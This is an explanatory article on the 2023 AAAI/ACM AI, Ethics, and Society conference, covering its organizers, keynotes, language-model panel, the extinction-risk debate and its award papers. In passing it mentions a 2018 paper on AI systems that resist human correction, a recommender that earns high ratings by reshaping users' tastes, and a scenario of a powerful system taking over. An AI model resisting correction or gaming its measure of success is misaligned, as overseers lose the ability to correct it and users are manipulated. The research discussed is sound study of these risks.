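# AIES 2023: the AI, Ethics, and Society conference in Montréal

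## Who organized AIES 2023 and how its program was made

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly academic meeting on the ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) run it, with ACM acting through its Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence (SIGAI). Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists submit papers, other researchers review them, and authors present the accepted papers at the meeting. The sixth AIES took place at the Palais des congrès in Montréal on 8–10 August 2023.

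AIES 2023 was the first AIES held after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Its success set off a public argument about which dangers of AI matter most. Some researchers warned of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a society or more, up to human extinction. Others replied that these warnings drew attention away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and false information. The timing of the Montréal program's preparation, and to a lesser extent the people who prepared it, affected how much of this argument it included.

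### How AIES began

ACM SIGAI announced the conference in 2017. In SIGAI's *New Conference*, the organizers pointed to growing concern about biased data, regulation, lost jobs and "value alignment" (making an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend). They argued that no single discipline could deal with these problems, and that researchers needed a scientific setting to address them. Their twelve suggested topics included fairness, law and the workforce, as well as value alignment, "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI".

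The first meeting ran on 1–3 February 2018 in New Orleans, just before AAAI's own, much larger conference. It opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The first paper session, held the next morning, was on value alignment, and one of its four papers, by Ryan Carey, was about AI systems that resist human correction. The sponsors listed in AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) include the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two nonprofits that work on risks to humanity as a whole, as well as DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM Research AI, the accounting firm PwC and Tulane University. Concern about very powerful AI was therefore part of AIES from the start, but other sessions in 2018 covered biased classifiers, legal responsibility and the ethics of driverless cars.

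The retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018) reports that registration sold out at more than 300 people. But the program was small, with 57 papers according to *AIES-24 Preface* (2024).

### The organizers in 2023

A steering committee convenes AIES each year, and program co-chairs from different fields design the technical program. In 2018 the four co-chairs covered AI, law, philosophy and jobs. By 2023 the fields were computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy.

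Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM, chaired the 2023 conference. She had been the program chair for AI in 2018. AIES's *Program Guide* (2023) lists four program co-chairs under her:

- Sanmay Das, a computer scientist at George Mason University, who also chaired SIGAI at the time
- Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer at the World Economic Forum
- Jenny Davis, a sociologist at the Australian National University
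- Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University

Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Montréal AI institute Mila, was local chair. Brent Venable (Tulane University), Su Lin Blodgett (Microsoft Research), Theodore Lechterman (IE University) and Wenbin Zhang (Michigan Technological University) ran the student program. Tasfia Mashiat and Gaurab Pokharel, both from George Mason University, were workflow chairs and helped organize the reviewing. Of these twelve organizers, only Rossi and Blodgett worked for technology companies.

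The steering committee's five members in 2018 were all computer scientists. AIES's *Steering Committee* lists the same five for 2023, plus the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh.

### From the call to the decisions

The co-chairs' *Call for Papers* listed 25 topics, including surveillance, jobs, geopolitics, content moderation, the environmental costs of AI, and AI and literature. Two of them, "Value alignment and moral decision making" and "Meaningful control, safety, and security of AI", come close to the concerns of people who worry about catastrophic risk. The list no longer included "Human-level AI", which had been on it six years earlier. It also did not mention language models or generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or other media).

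The co-chairs described the list as illustrative and welcomed any paper on an ethical or social issue of AI that cut across their fields. "Value alignment" is also a broad term at AIES, where it can cover both a driverless car's choices and the control of a superhuman system. Still, the list gives a fair idea of what the organizers had in mind when they wrote it, and a boom in chatbots was not their main concern.

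Authors submitted papers of six to ten pages, normally no more than 8,000 words before references, by 15 March 2023. Review was double-blind, so authors removed their names from their papers and did not know who was reviewing them. They had to state the paper's main disciplines on the first page, which helped the chairs pick reviewers. This choice matters more at AIES than at most computer science conferences, since a legal argument and a proof about a fairness measure need reviewers with different expertise. The co-chairs scheduled their decisions for 5 May. At least one author of each accepted paper had to register, attend and present it.

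AIES let accepted authors publish a one-page abstract in the proceedings instead of the full paper, with a link to the full paper that had to work for at least two years. In computer science a conference paper usually counts as the final publication, but lawyers, philosophers and social scientists mostly publish in journals, and some journals will not consider results that have already appeared in a conference volume. Reviewers judged the full paper by the same standard in either case. A paper already under review at a journal could be accepted only as an abstract. The option dates from the first call in 2017, and without it the conference would probably have had trouble attracting the researchers from outside computer science it was founded to bring in. The drawback is that the proceedings contain only a page on some of the work presented.

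Authors had about three and a half months between the release of ChatGPT and the submission deadline, enough for a quick experiment but not for a long study. OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's original model, on 14 March, the day before papers were due. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, the sponsor from 2018, published its open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May, after the decisions were out. Authors may have touched up their papers before August, but reviewers had judged the March versions. If the main-track papers hardly respond to that spring's public quarrel, the timing is much of the reason, and one cannot infer that AIES researchers had weighed the warnings and dismissed them. The invited talks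 are better evidence, since speakers could write them much closer to the conference.

Das, at least, was well aware of the shift by the end of the summer. He and the group's other officers wrote in the *SIGAI Annual Report* (Das, Mattei and colleagues, 2023) of a "blinding focus" on generative AI, which they thought carried both opportunities and risks for everyone else in the field. Later calls for papers reflected the shift. The 2026 call, which the research program AlgoSoc reprinted in *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, includes the topic "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" (scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard or too numerous for them to check directly). It also bars text generated by a language model unless the text is part of an experiment, a rule the 2023 call did not have.

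### Three days in Montréal

AIES (2023) invited attendees to an informal opening reception at Mila on the evening of Monday 7 August. From Tuesday on, all the talks took place in one room, 510AC, with posters in 510BD on the same floor. There were no parallel sessions, so machine learning researchers who came for the fairness algorithms would also hear the lawyers if they stayed for the whole program.

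| Day | Invited sessions | Paper sessions | Posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 August | Opening keynote; panel on large language models | 1, 2 and 3 | 6–8 p.m., with reception |
| Wednesday 9 August | Panel on public-facing AI; second keynote | 4, 5 and 6 | 6–8 p.m., with reception |
| Thursday 10 August | Closing keynote | 7 | 9:40–11:40 a.m. |

The organizers also set aside fifteen minutes on Wednesday morning to announce the awards.

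By a count of the entries in the AIES guide, 26 papers got a full talk, and another 40 got a poster and a lightning talk of a few minutes. PhD students gave lightning talks in the same sessions. The first session fitted 24 presentations into just under two hours: five full talks, seven lightning talks by students, and twelve on main-track papers. A lightning talk is too short to lay out an argument about moral philosophy, so for most of the program, any real discussion must have happened at the posters.

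People could also attend remotely. Das and colleagues reported that SIGAI had decided the conferences it sponsors should preferably support remote attendance, especially for speakers. The AIES organizers planned to send access details the day before the conference opened. Rossi, Das and colleagues (2023) edited the *Proceedings of the 2023 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, which ACM published. The volume was available by 1 September, when Smith (2023) announced it on the news site AIhub in *Proceedings from #AIES2023 now available*.

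### Students and sponsors

The student track was a separate competition for PhD students, with a deadline of 12 May and decisions due on 26 May. AIES's *Call for Papers (Students)* (2023) promised accepted students free registration and a travel stipend that varied with financial need. They would give a lightning talk, show a poster, meet in small groups with other students and get advice from senior scholars. Students who already had a paper in the main track still had to apply separately.

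The chairs were selecting students more than papers, so AIES's *Submission Packet Instructions* limited each application to one author. Each applicant sent a two-page research summary, a CV, a financial statement and a page on what they hoped to gain from the conference and could add to it. Computer science students were generally to present their thesis work, while those in the humanities and social sciences could present any original project. The chairs considered the quality and relevance of the work and the applicant's progress, contribution to diversity and capacity to benefit. Accepted students could publish their summaries in the proceedings.

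The guide lists 34 student posters, with ten on Tuesday, ten on Wednesday and fourteen on Thursday. All but one of the students also gave a lightning talk. The first AIES had taken 20 students from 65 applicants. Students applied two months after the main deadline and could describe unfinished work, so they could take up newer topics, and a few did. Daniel Affsprung presented on the users that generative AI presupposes, Nora Freya Lindemann on language models as search engines, and Aidan Kierans on a "roadmap" to alignment and control. Most of the others worked on subjects that would have fitted any recent AIES, such as explanations of model decisions, fair rankings, European platform law and algorithms in housing services.

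Sponsors helped pay for the conference. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* offered four levels, at $30,000 (platinum), $20,000 (gold), $10,000 (silver) and $5,000 (bronze), and the money went to PhD students, invited speakers, social events and lower registration fees. AIES (2023) named Sony AI as a gold sponsor on the conference website. Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, lists Google, Google DeepMind, PwC and the philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures as platinum sponsors, Sony AI as gold and JPMorgan Chase as silver. This is a third-party list, so it should be treated with some caution. If it is right, the six sponsors would have paid $150,000 at the advertised prices, half of the platinum money came from Google and its AI laboratory, and neither of the two existential-risk nonprofits that sponsored the 2018 conference was still a sponsor.

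AIES kept growing after Montréal. Varshney and colleagues report that the chairs of the 2024 meeting sent a record 468 papers out for review and accepted a record 150, or 32%. That meeting was in San José, California, and the next was in Madrid in October 2025, according to AI Matters' *Conference Reports* (2025). The ninth and latest took place in Malmö, Sweden, on 12–14 October 2026, according to AAAI (2026).

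## The keynote talks and the panel on large language models

Unlike the paper authors, the invited speakers had time to respond to the events of spring 2023, but only one of the three keynotes had generative AI in its title. The debate over whether AI could cause human extinction came up mainly in the panel on language models, where nobody sided with those warning of it.

### Zimmermann on the pace of deployment

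Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, opened the conference with "The Generative AI Deployment Rush: How to Democratize the Politics of Pace". She called for more caution and better-reasoned debate, according to *Just One Byte*, a feature in her university's L&S Magazine. She told the magazine that a "very small group of actors" can decide alone to release very powerful tools, leaving citizens and governments to catch up.

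Zimmermann's *Democratizing AI*, the abstract of a September 2024 talk, gives the argument in more detail, though the Montréal version may have differed. Technology companies used to fight any rule that might slow them down, but they now support various regulatory proposals. Zimmermann thinks this changes less than it seems to, because the same few companies still choose when and how to release new systems, and governments can only react. She concludes that deployment is a political question and that democratic publics must regain control over its pace and scale.

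The emphasis on pace separates this from an ordinary call for regulation. A rule that comes a year late is weaker, because once people have built their work around a tool, taking it away is far more disruptive than never releasing it would have been.

In a later essay, *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers two objections to public control of AI. The first is that democracies often decide badly because they are slow, polarized and easily misled. She grants this but thinks control by corporate boards is worse, and would rather repair the newsrooms and civic groups that keep the public informed. The second is that public control is impossible because a few firms have already captured AI development. She replies that such fatalism helps bring that outcome about.

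Neither reply covers what should happen while the public is still deciding. If companies may release a system in the meantime, they keep most of the power she wants to take from them, but if they have to wait, whoever runs the process can block a useful tool by being slow. Any scheme for democratic control over pace needs a default for this period.

### What "democratize" can mean

AI companies also like to talk about democratizing AI, and they usually mean something else. A paper in Wednesday's program sorts out the meanings. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four:

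| What people want to democratize | Aim | Example of a method | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | More people benefit from AI tools | Cheaper tools and simpler interfaces | A drug-discovery tool can also help someone design toxins |
| Development | More people build and check AI | Sharing models, granting computing time | Others can modify a shared model for harm |
| Profits | AI's wealth reaches more people | Taxes, or a binding promise to donate part of any enormous profits | Badly run redistribution can worsen inequality |
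| Governance | The people affected help decide about all of the above | Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot | Public participation is costly and cumbersome |

These aims can conflict. If the public wants to restrict access to some kinds of AI, democratic governance means less democratic development. Seger and colleagues hold that governance should then take priority, because wide access is good only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" when that is all one means. They also warn that restrictions may fail in practice. Meta gave only approved researchers access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its LLaMA language model, but within weeks anyone could download them.

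The argument for putting governance first conflates people's interests with their decisions. A medical tool can help patients who never voted on it, and a majority can vote for something that hurts a minority. Still, the distinction makes Zimmermann's position much clearer, since her subject is governance, particularly the timing of releases. Zimmermann (2026) also separates access to generative AI from control over it in the announcement of a later talk, *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*.

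Researchers have also used the word loosely. *Understanding “Democratization” in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examines every use of "democra-" words in papers from several leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and finds that "democratization" mostly refers to broader access. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues tried to make the governance sense more practical with a scale of "democracy levels" that outsiders can use to judge how much control a company has actually handed over. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who sat on the Montréal panel, is a co-author.

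### Morgenstern on data that shift

Jamie Morgenstern, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and Amazon, gave the second keynote, "Changing distributions and preferences in learning systems". A machine learning system normally works best on data that resemble its training data. When the data change, which researchers call distribution shift, its predictions can get worse. The abstract in AIES's *Keynotes and panelists* (2023) gives three sources of shift in data about people:

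- Someone joins datasets gathered in different contexts.
- People's preferences affect which systems they give their data to.
- A system's recommendations change the preferences themselves.

Morgenstern had already published on the last two. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, models people who move between competing services. If a social media platform recommends dull content to young users, they spend less time there. The platform then has less data about them and serves them even worse, while a rival that suits them gets better. Under the model's assumptions, the only lasting outcomes are those where each group ends up with a single service. More competition tends to lower the total error, because a neglected group can find a service that learns to serve it, whereas if only one service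 existed, the group could only leave.

Dean and colleagues point out that the same could happen with language models. If one is better at creative writing and another at homework questions, each will attract more of the prompts it already handles well. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) extends this work to users who also have a fixed preference for one platform, and examines services that specialize too far.

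*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) uses a simple model of how recommendations change people's tastes. A person's taste p and an item q are both vectors (lists of numbers) of length 1. The person's liking for the item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each viewing, the taste becomes p + η(p·q)q, scaled back to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the person is. People's tastes therefore move toward items they like and away from items they dislike.

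If someone barely likes an item, with p·q = 0.1, and η is 1, one viewing raises their liking to about 0.20, three raise it to 0.63, and five to 0.95. If they start at −0.1 instead, five viewings lower it to −0.95. A smaller η slows the change but doesn't affect where it ends.

A recommender can earn nearly perfect ratings by repeatedly showing one mildly agreeable item. It appears to have learned the person's tastes, but it has changed them. Dean and Morgenstern therefore aim to keep people's tastes close to where they started, and they give an algorithm that roughly does so if the catalog is varied enough. These results are theorems about a model, and real people also get bored, which makes them like a repeated item less. Good teachers change people's tastes too, so it isn't obvious that tastes should stay the same.

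A system that scores well by changing the people who rate it is a small, concrete case of an alignment problem, and Dean and Morgenstern themselves connect recommenders to "value alignment". The abstract doesn't mention language models or catastrophic risk.

### Ricaurte Quijano on the majority world

Paola Ricaurte Quijano, a media scholar at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico and an associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, closed the conference with a talk titled "AI for/by the majority world". "Majority world" is her preferred term for the Global South. Her subtitle contrasted technologies that dispossess people with technologies of "radical care". In a post collected by AIhub (2023), one attendee reported that she described the global majority as poor, not male, not English-speaking and not served by technology.

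That May, Ricaurte Quijano had given a related talk, *AI Ethics for the majority world*, for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. She argued that AI is mainly a question of power, with some people controlling how companies develop and deploy it and others living with the results. She thinks the usual focus on biased algorithms is too narrow because it leaves out the water and energy that data centers use, the mines, the badly paid labor, the displaced communities and the dumps for old equipment. Her examples included protests against a planned data center in Chile. In *Ethics for the majority world*, Ricaurte (2022) calls the dominant form of AI a force capable of violence on a global scale.

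Her alternative comes from *tequio*, a practice of communal work among Indigenous people in Mexico. In the slides for her May talk, *AI ethics for the majority world*, Ricaurte (2023) quotes the Mixe activist Yásnaya Aguilar, who imagines technology as a common good that everyone helps to make, somewhat like open-source software. Such technology would serve a life with dignity rather than endless growth.

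This is a much larger claim about harm than most AI ethics papers make, and the evidence in the May talk is uneven. The figures on carbon emissions describe rich countries' consumption in general and don't show how much of it is due to AI. The talk also doesn't explain how communal work could produce something as expensive as a large language model. She adds to the 2023 debate by describing enormous harm that an existing industry already does to people who are seldom consulted, whereas the catastrophic-risk camp mostly asked what a future system might do to everyone.

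### The quarrel outside the conference

The pause letter was dated a week after the paper deadline, but most people heard about it a little later. Kahn (2023) covered it on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and it eventually drew more than 30,000 signatories, according to Aguirre (2024) in *The Pause Letter*. Some signatories were close to AIES. The names listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* start with Yoshua Bengio, the head of Mila, which hosted the opening reception, and include Bart Selman, a past president of AAAI.

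The letter warned of a possible "loss of control of our civilization", but its request was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* explain that it covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, which few companies could do. Other research could continue, and existing products could stay on sale.

Objections to the letter came within days. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported on 31 March that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it. The DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded to study AI outside the big companies, published a reply that CSET's *Worth Knowing* presented as the other side of the public debate. The reply's writers, known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, said the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored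 the harm that companies deploying AI were already doing. Gebru also co-authored an AIES 2023 paper on AI art.

In April a group of the field's leaders from AAAI, including AIES chair Francesca Rossi, published a letter calling for more work on both the short-term and the longer-term effects of AI. On 30 May, ten weeks before the panel, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

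### "Large Language Models: Hype, Hope, and Harm"

The panel met on Tuesday afternoon, with the philosopher Alex John London as moderator. AIhub's *#AIES2023* (2023) summarizes what each person said.

Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and AI researcher at Stanford, objected to news reports suggesting that a model could practice medicine because it had passed a medical exam. New treatments normally go through a long approval process, but many colleagues had adopted language models without any approval. In some places GPT-4 was already connected to the patient database and was drafting replies to patients without their knowledge. Nobody had a framework for vetting these uses, and doctors had no training in them. She did hope that models could take over some of the paperwork that wears doctors out.

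Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, asked what a client should pay a lawyer who charges by the hour if ChatGPT cuts the time needed to write a document from ten hours to one. He also worried about invented citations, student exams and fake video. He knew of at least two cases from the previous year in which someone had presented fake video as evidence.

Kate Larson, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, was the most enthusiastic about the research. People can now build systems they had shelved for lack of good language abilities. But she said the hype was affecting funding for other areas of machine learning, and that young researchers who compare a university's computing resources with a company's may decide against an academic career.

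Daneshjou wanted a regulatory framework in place before anyone releases a model into a high-risk setting, but Marchant preferred voluntary guidelines because government moves too slowly to keep up. Zimmermann had made nearly the same observation that morning but drew the opposite conclusion. Marchant's position is stronger where a mistake is easy to undo, as with a bad first draft of a contract. It's much weaker in a hospital, because his reason for going without rules would also have applied to new drugs.

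Larson and Daneshjou both doubted that people who talk about AGI or superintelligence know what they mean, and said that people often use the terms to hype a product. To count as AGI in medicine, a system would need every competency of a physician, and it would need the equivalent for every other profession. They thought this would take quite a few more major advances.

The complaint about definitions still holds, but the sense of distance is much less convincing now. In October 2026 AIhub was listing an article called *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*, about how language models are disrupting all parts of the mathematical community. The physician test still stands, since the article is about mathematics and not medicine, but disrupting a whole research field goes far beyond passing an exam.

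The other panel, on Wednesday morning, was about developing, deploying and auditing public-facing AI. AIES lists Patrick Fowler, Hoda Heidari and Christo Wilson as the speakers, with Sanmay Das as moderator.

### Do warnings of extinction drown out present harms?

All four panelists agreed that AI is already doing real harm and that talk of existential risk was drowning out discussion of it. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh, feared that governments would make decisions based on the existential threat. She also regretted that the two camps traded posts on social media instead of having a real discussion, and she wanted those who warn of extinction to try to understand everyday harms. According to AIhub, nobody on the panel itself argued for putting existential risk first.

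In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in PNAS, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested at least part of the claim that talk of existential risk is "drowning out" immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and false information. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

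This is good evidence against the simplest version of the panel's claim, in which one fear displaces another. It's much weaker evidence about Kasirzadeh's worry, because a survey respondent can be very concerned about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and funders have limited money. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to months of coverage. Finding out whether policymakers were distracted would require comparing how they used their time and budgets before and after the spring of 2023.

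The people issuing the warnings argued that if a future system could escape human control, it would be too late to act once it had caused harm. Concern about the future also doesn't have to compete with concern about the present, because some measures help with both. The two camps can be close. Seger and colleagues, for example, expect harm, misuse and misalignment to become more severe as AI improves, citing both a paper on the alignment problem and the one by Gebru and her co-authors. They conclude that there may be a case for some restraint. Their paper was due a week before the date on the pause letter.

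Zimmermann offers a third view in *How to really democratize AI*. She thinks hype and doom both distract from the question of who controls AI. Her complaint differs from the panel's, since a government could spend all its time on present harms and still leave every important decision to the companies.

Kasirzadeh later reframed the dispute in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which separates decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the familiar scenario in which a very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe, for instance by taking over. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic shocks, that build up and interact. They gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

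If accumulative risk is real, then some of what the panel called everyday harm is also an early stage of existential risk, and reducing it serves both camps. It is hard to tell which harms these are, because almost any harm could weaken a society a little, and societies have also absorbed a great deal of disruption without collapsing. A government would need to know which harms reinforce each other, and how strongly, before it could use the idea to decide where to start.

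## The three papers honored by the conference

The three papers honored at AIES 2023 cover how well US agencies follow their own rules on AI, how programmers check their models for unfairness, and what kinds of harm algorithms cause. None is mainly about large language models, and none discusses catastrophic risk. A year later the best paper was about red-teaming generative AI (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the #AIES2024 best paper awards* (2024).

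Timing again explains much of this. Recruitment for the student paper ran between April and June 2022, source coding for the runner-up finished in July, and the main records for the best paper closed on 23 November, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The judges could still have picked a paper on generative AI, since the program had several.

AIES printed its program before it announced the awards, so the evidence for who won comes from the winners and their universities. Stanford Law School's *RegLab Students Make an Impact with Award-Winning Scholarship* reports the best paper award, and Australian National University's *AIES 2023 Best Paper Award* reports the honorable mention. TU Delft's *Best student paper award at AIES 2023* uses "best student paper" in the heading but "best paper" in the text. The heading is almost certainly right, because AIhub collected a post from the day of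 the announcement in which a co-author called it the Best Student Paper Award. All three teams had a full talk that day, a Wednesday.

### Do US agencies follow their own AI rules?

Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui were law students at Stanford, and Daniel Ho, a professor there, advised them. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, asked whether the US government could carry out AI policies that already had the force of law. They tracked three:

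- Executive Order 13,859 (2019), the "AI Leadership Order", told agencies to support AI research, open up data and computing power, and plan how they would regulate AI.
- Executive Order 13,960 (2020), the "Trustworthy AI Order", set nine principles for the government's own use of AI and told agencies to publish lists of their uses.
- The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for guidance on buying and using AI, a center of expertise, and a job category for AI specialists.

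The researchers read each text line by line for instructions such as "shall publish", found 45 requirements, and searched public records for each one. They counted a requirement as met if the agency had done what the law required, even late. They counted vaguer duties with no end date as met if public information strongly suggested that agencies were carrying them out. They counted a requirement as unmet if its deadline had passed with no public confirmation, or if the evidence suggested that it had not been met. They marked the status as unknown if the government had published too little to tell, often because no one was required to publish anything.

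| Law | Requirements | Met | Unknown | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text says 11 met but also gives 27%, which only fits 12.

All seven unmet requirements had deadlines. They include all four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act, such as the new job category and an estimate of how many AI specialists each agency would need. Agencies met some of the other requirements late. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline.

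Agencies may have met some of the 26 unknown requirements without telling anyone. If they met all 26, the share of requirements met would be 84%, so the evidence is consistent with any figure from 27% to 84%. Lawrence and colleagues present their main finding as what they could verify, and it does not prove that agencies ignored most of the law.

The objection is much weaker for two requirements the researchers studied more closely, because publication was legally mandatory. Agencies with regulatory powers had to post a plan for AI regulation by May 2021. Nobody had published a list of these agencies, and the researchers got no answer when they asked a member of the responsible committee. They identified 41 likely agencies and found plans from five. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four planned actions, while the Department of Energy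 wrote "None" in every section.

Agencies also had to post an inventory of their AI uses by March 2022. Of 220 agencies that the order might cover, 168 (76%) had no inventory and did not appear in their parent department's. Some of these may not use AI, and the order didn't make clear whether agencies without AI had to post anything. So Lawrence and colleagues looked separately at 49 agencies that an earlier report had found using AI, and 23 of them (47%) had published no inventory. Some of the published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travelers entering and leaving the country, even though it runs a public website about the system.

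Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of staff, expertise and leadership, made worse by vague orders. By one estimate, 60% of new machine learning PhDs in 2020 went into industry and less than 2% into government. The explanation is plausible, but the study measures compliance, not its causes. As Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge, President Trump issued the second order after he had lost the 2020 election, and officials may have doubted that it would last. Few comparable studies exist of laws on other subjects, so this record may also be no worse than usual.

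The paper had some effect before the conference honored it. Lawrence and colleagues released an early version in December 2022, and eight more departments and agencies then posted an inventory or a statement that they had nothing to list. Lawrence told Stanford Law School that members of Congress and the White House responded almost immediately, and that OMB revised its guidance. She also wanted agencies to have chief AI officers, which OMB required in March 2024. The memorandum that replaced that policy in April 2025, M-25-21, kept both the officers and the yearly public inventory. Congress had already required the inventory in the defense act for 2023. These requirements don't guarantee that the inventories are complete, and the border agency's was not.

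In a footnote, Lawrence and colleagues object to the Trustworthy AI Order's exemption for AI that is part of a common commercial product, because an agency might rely on ChatGPT for something important. Their findings matter to both sides of that spring's dispute, since people on each side wanted governments to do more, and an agency that can't list the AI it uses would struggle to inspect a company's most powerful model or a hospital's chatbot.

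### What a fairness toolkit computes

Lawrence and colleagues complain that agencies treated their duties as a checklist. The best student paper found a similar habit in how machine learning developers use fairness toolkits. These are code libraries that measure whether a model treats groups differently and can adjust the model if it does.

Suppose a hospital has a model that flags patients who are likely to be readmitted within 30 days, so that a nurse can visit them. Here are invented results for two groups:

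| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients the model flags | 30 | 30 |
| Patients who are in fact readmitted | 40 | 20 |
| Readmitted patients the model had flagged | 24 | 18 |

One common measure, demographic parity, compares how often the model flags each group. Both rates are 30%, so the model appears perfectly fair. Another, equal opportunity, compares the rates only among patients who did come back. The model flagged 24 of 40 in group A (60%) and 18 of 20 in group B (90%), a gap of 30 percentage points. By this measure the model is quite unfair, since it misses 40% of the patients in group A who needed help and only 10% of those in group B.

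The toolkit can close the gap by lowering the score at which the model flags someone in group A. If the model then flags 45 people in that group, including 36 of the 40, it catches 90% in both groups. But the flag rates are now 45% and 30%, so the model fails the first test. It also treats two patients with the same risk score differently because of their group, which some scholars consider direct discrimination.

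The code does all this in moments, but somebody still has to decide which gap matters and whether being flagged is good for the patient. Being flagged helps if it leads to a nurse's visit, but not if an insurer uses the same prediction to charge the patient more. The method also requires outcomes that can be counted. A chatbot that drafts replies to patients has no flag rate, so a developer would first have to decide what to count.

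### Thirty practitioners and two medical tasks

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, asked whether toolkits help people think about such questions or let people skip them. They interviewed 30 practitioners who develop, deploy or evaluate machine learning models in fields such as health care, finance and predictive maintenance. Eleven had used a toolkit called FairLearn, nine had used IBM's AIF360, and the other ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness.

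Everyone worked through the readmission problem with a real dataset, explaining their choices aloud. The ten newcomers then got a tutorial on one of the toolkits and tried a second task, predicting for an insurer how much medical care people would use. Balayn and colleagues could then compare the newcomers before and after the tutorial, and with people who already knew the toolkits.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterward they discussed how their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed the fairness measures against each other and against accuracy, and looked for ways to correct the model. But six of the ten newcomers, four of nine people with more experience and two of the eleven most experienced ran every measure the toolkit offered without asking what each one meant, and accepted the model once the numbers reached a level that they had often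 picked arbitrarily. More than half of the experienced practitioners worried about this kind of use, and one said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

The toolkits had no visible effect, good or bad, on how people thought about harms that the measures leave out, such as whether anyone should build the model at all. It also made no notable difference which of the two toolkits someone used. What did seem to matter was the person and the employer:

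- Ten participants had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines, and all of them chose measures to suit the case. Seven of the ten newcomers looked at every measure without reflecting on its meaning.
- People with long experience in machine learning thought of more harms, and some checked subgroups of patients without knowing the formal measure for it.
- Three participants had also trained in ethics, industrial design or sociology, and they were more critical of their own work.
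- Many employers gave no time or credit for work on harms and left it unclear who was responsible. Often whoever had ordered the model had the last word on using it.

Well-intentioned teaching could also mislead people. Three participants had learned about AI's energy use from the 2021 paper by Gebru and her co-authors on the dangers of large language models. They concluded that energy use was a problem for those models but not for simpler ones.

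The before-and-after comparison of newcomers makes it hard to isolate the toolkit's effect, because they received it along with a tutorial and up to two hours of conversation with a researcher who kept asking about harm. One newcomer said the discussion had changed their mind more than the toolkit had. A group that had the conversation without the toolkit would have helped to separate the two effects. The interviewers saw people misuse the toolkits but could only infer why. The subgroups are also very small, and Balayn and colleagues want larger quantitative studies to test the factors they list.

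### Five classes of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) lists harms to look for beyond the fairness measures. A harm is "sociotechnical" when it arises from a technical system together with the people and institutions around it. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, and the paper is mainly for practitioners who know little about the subject.

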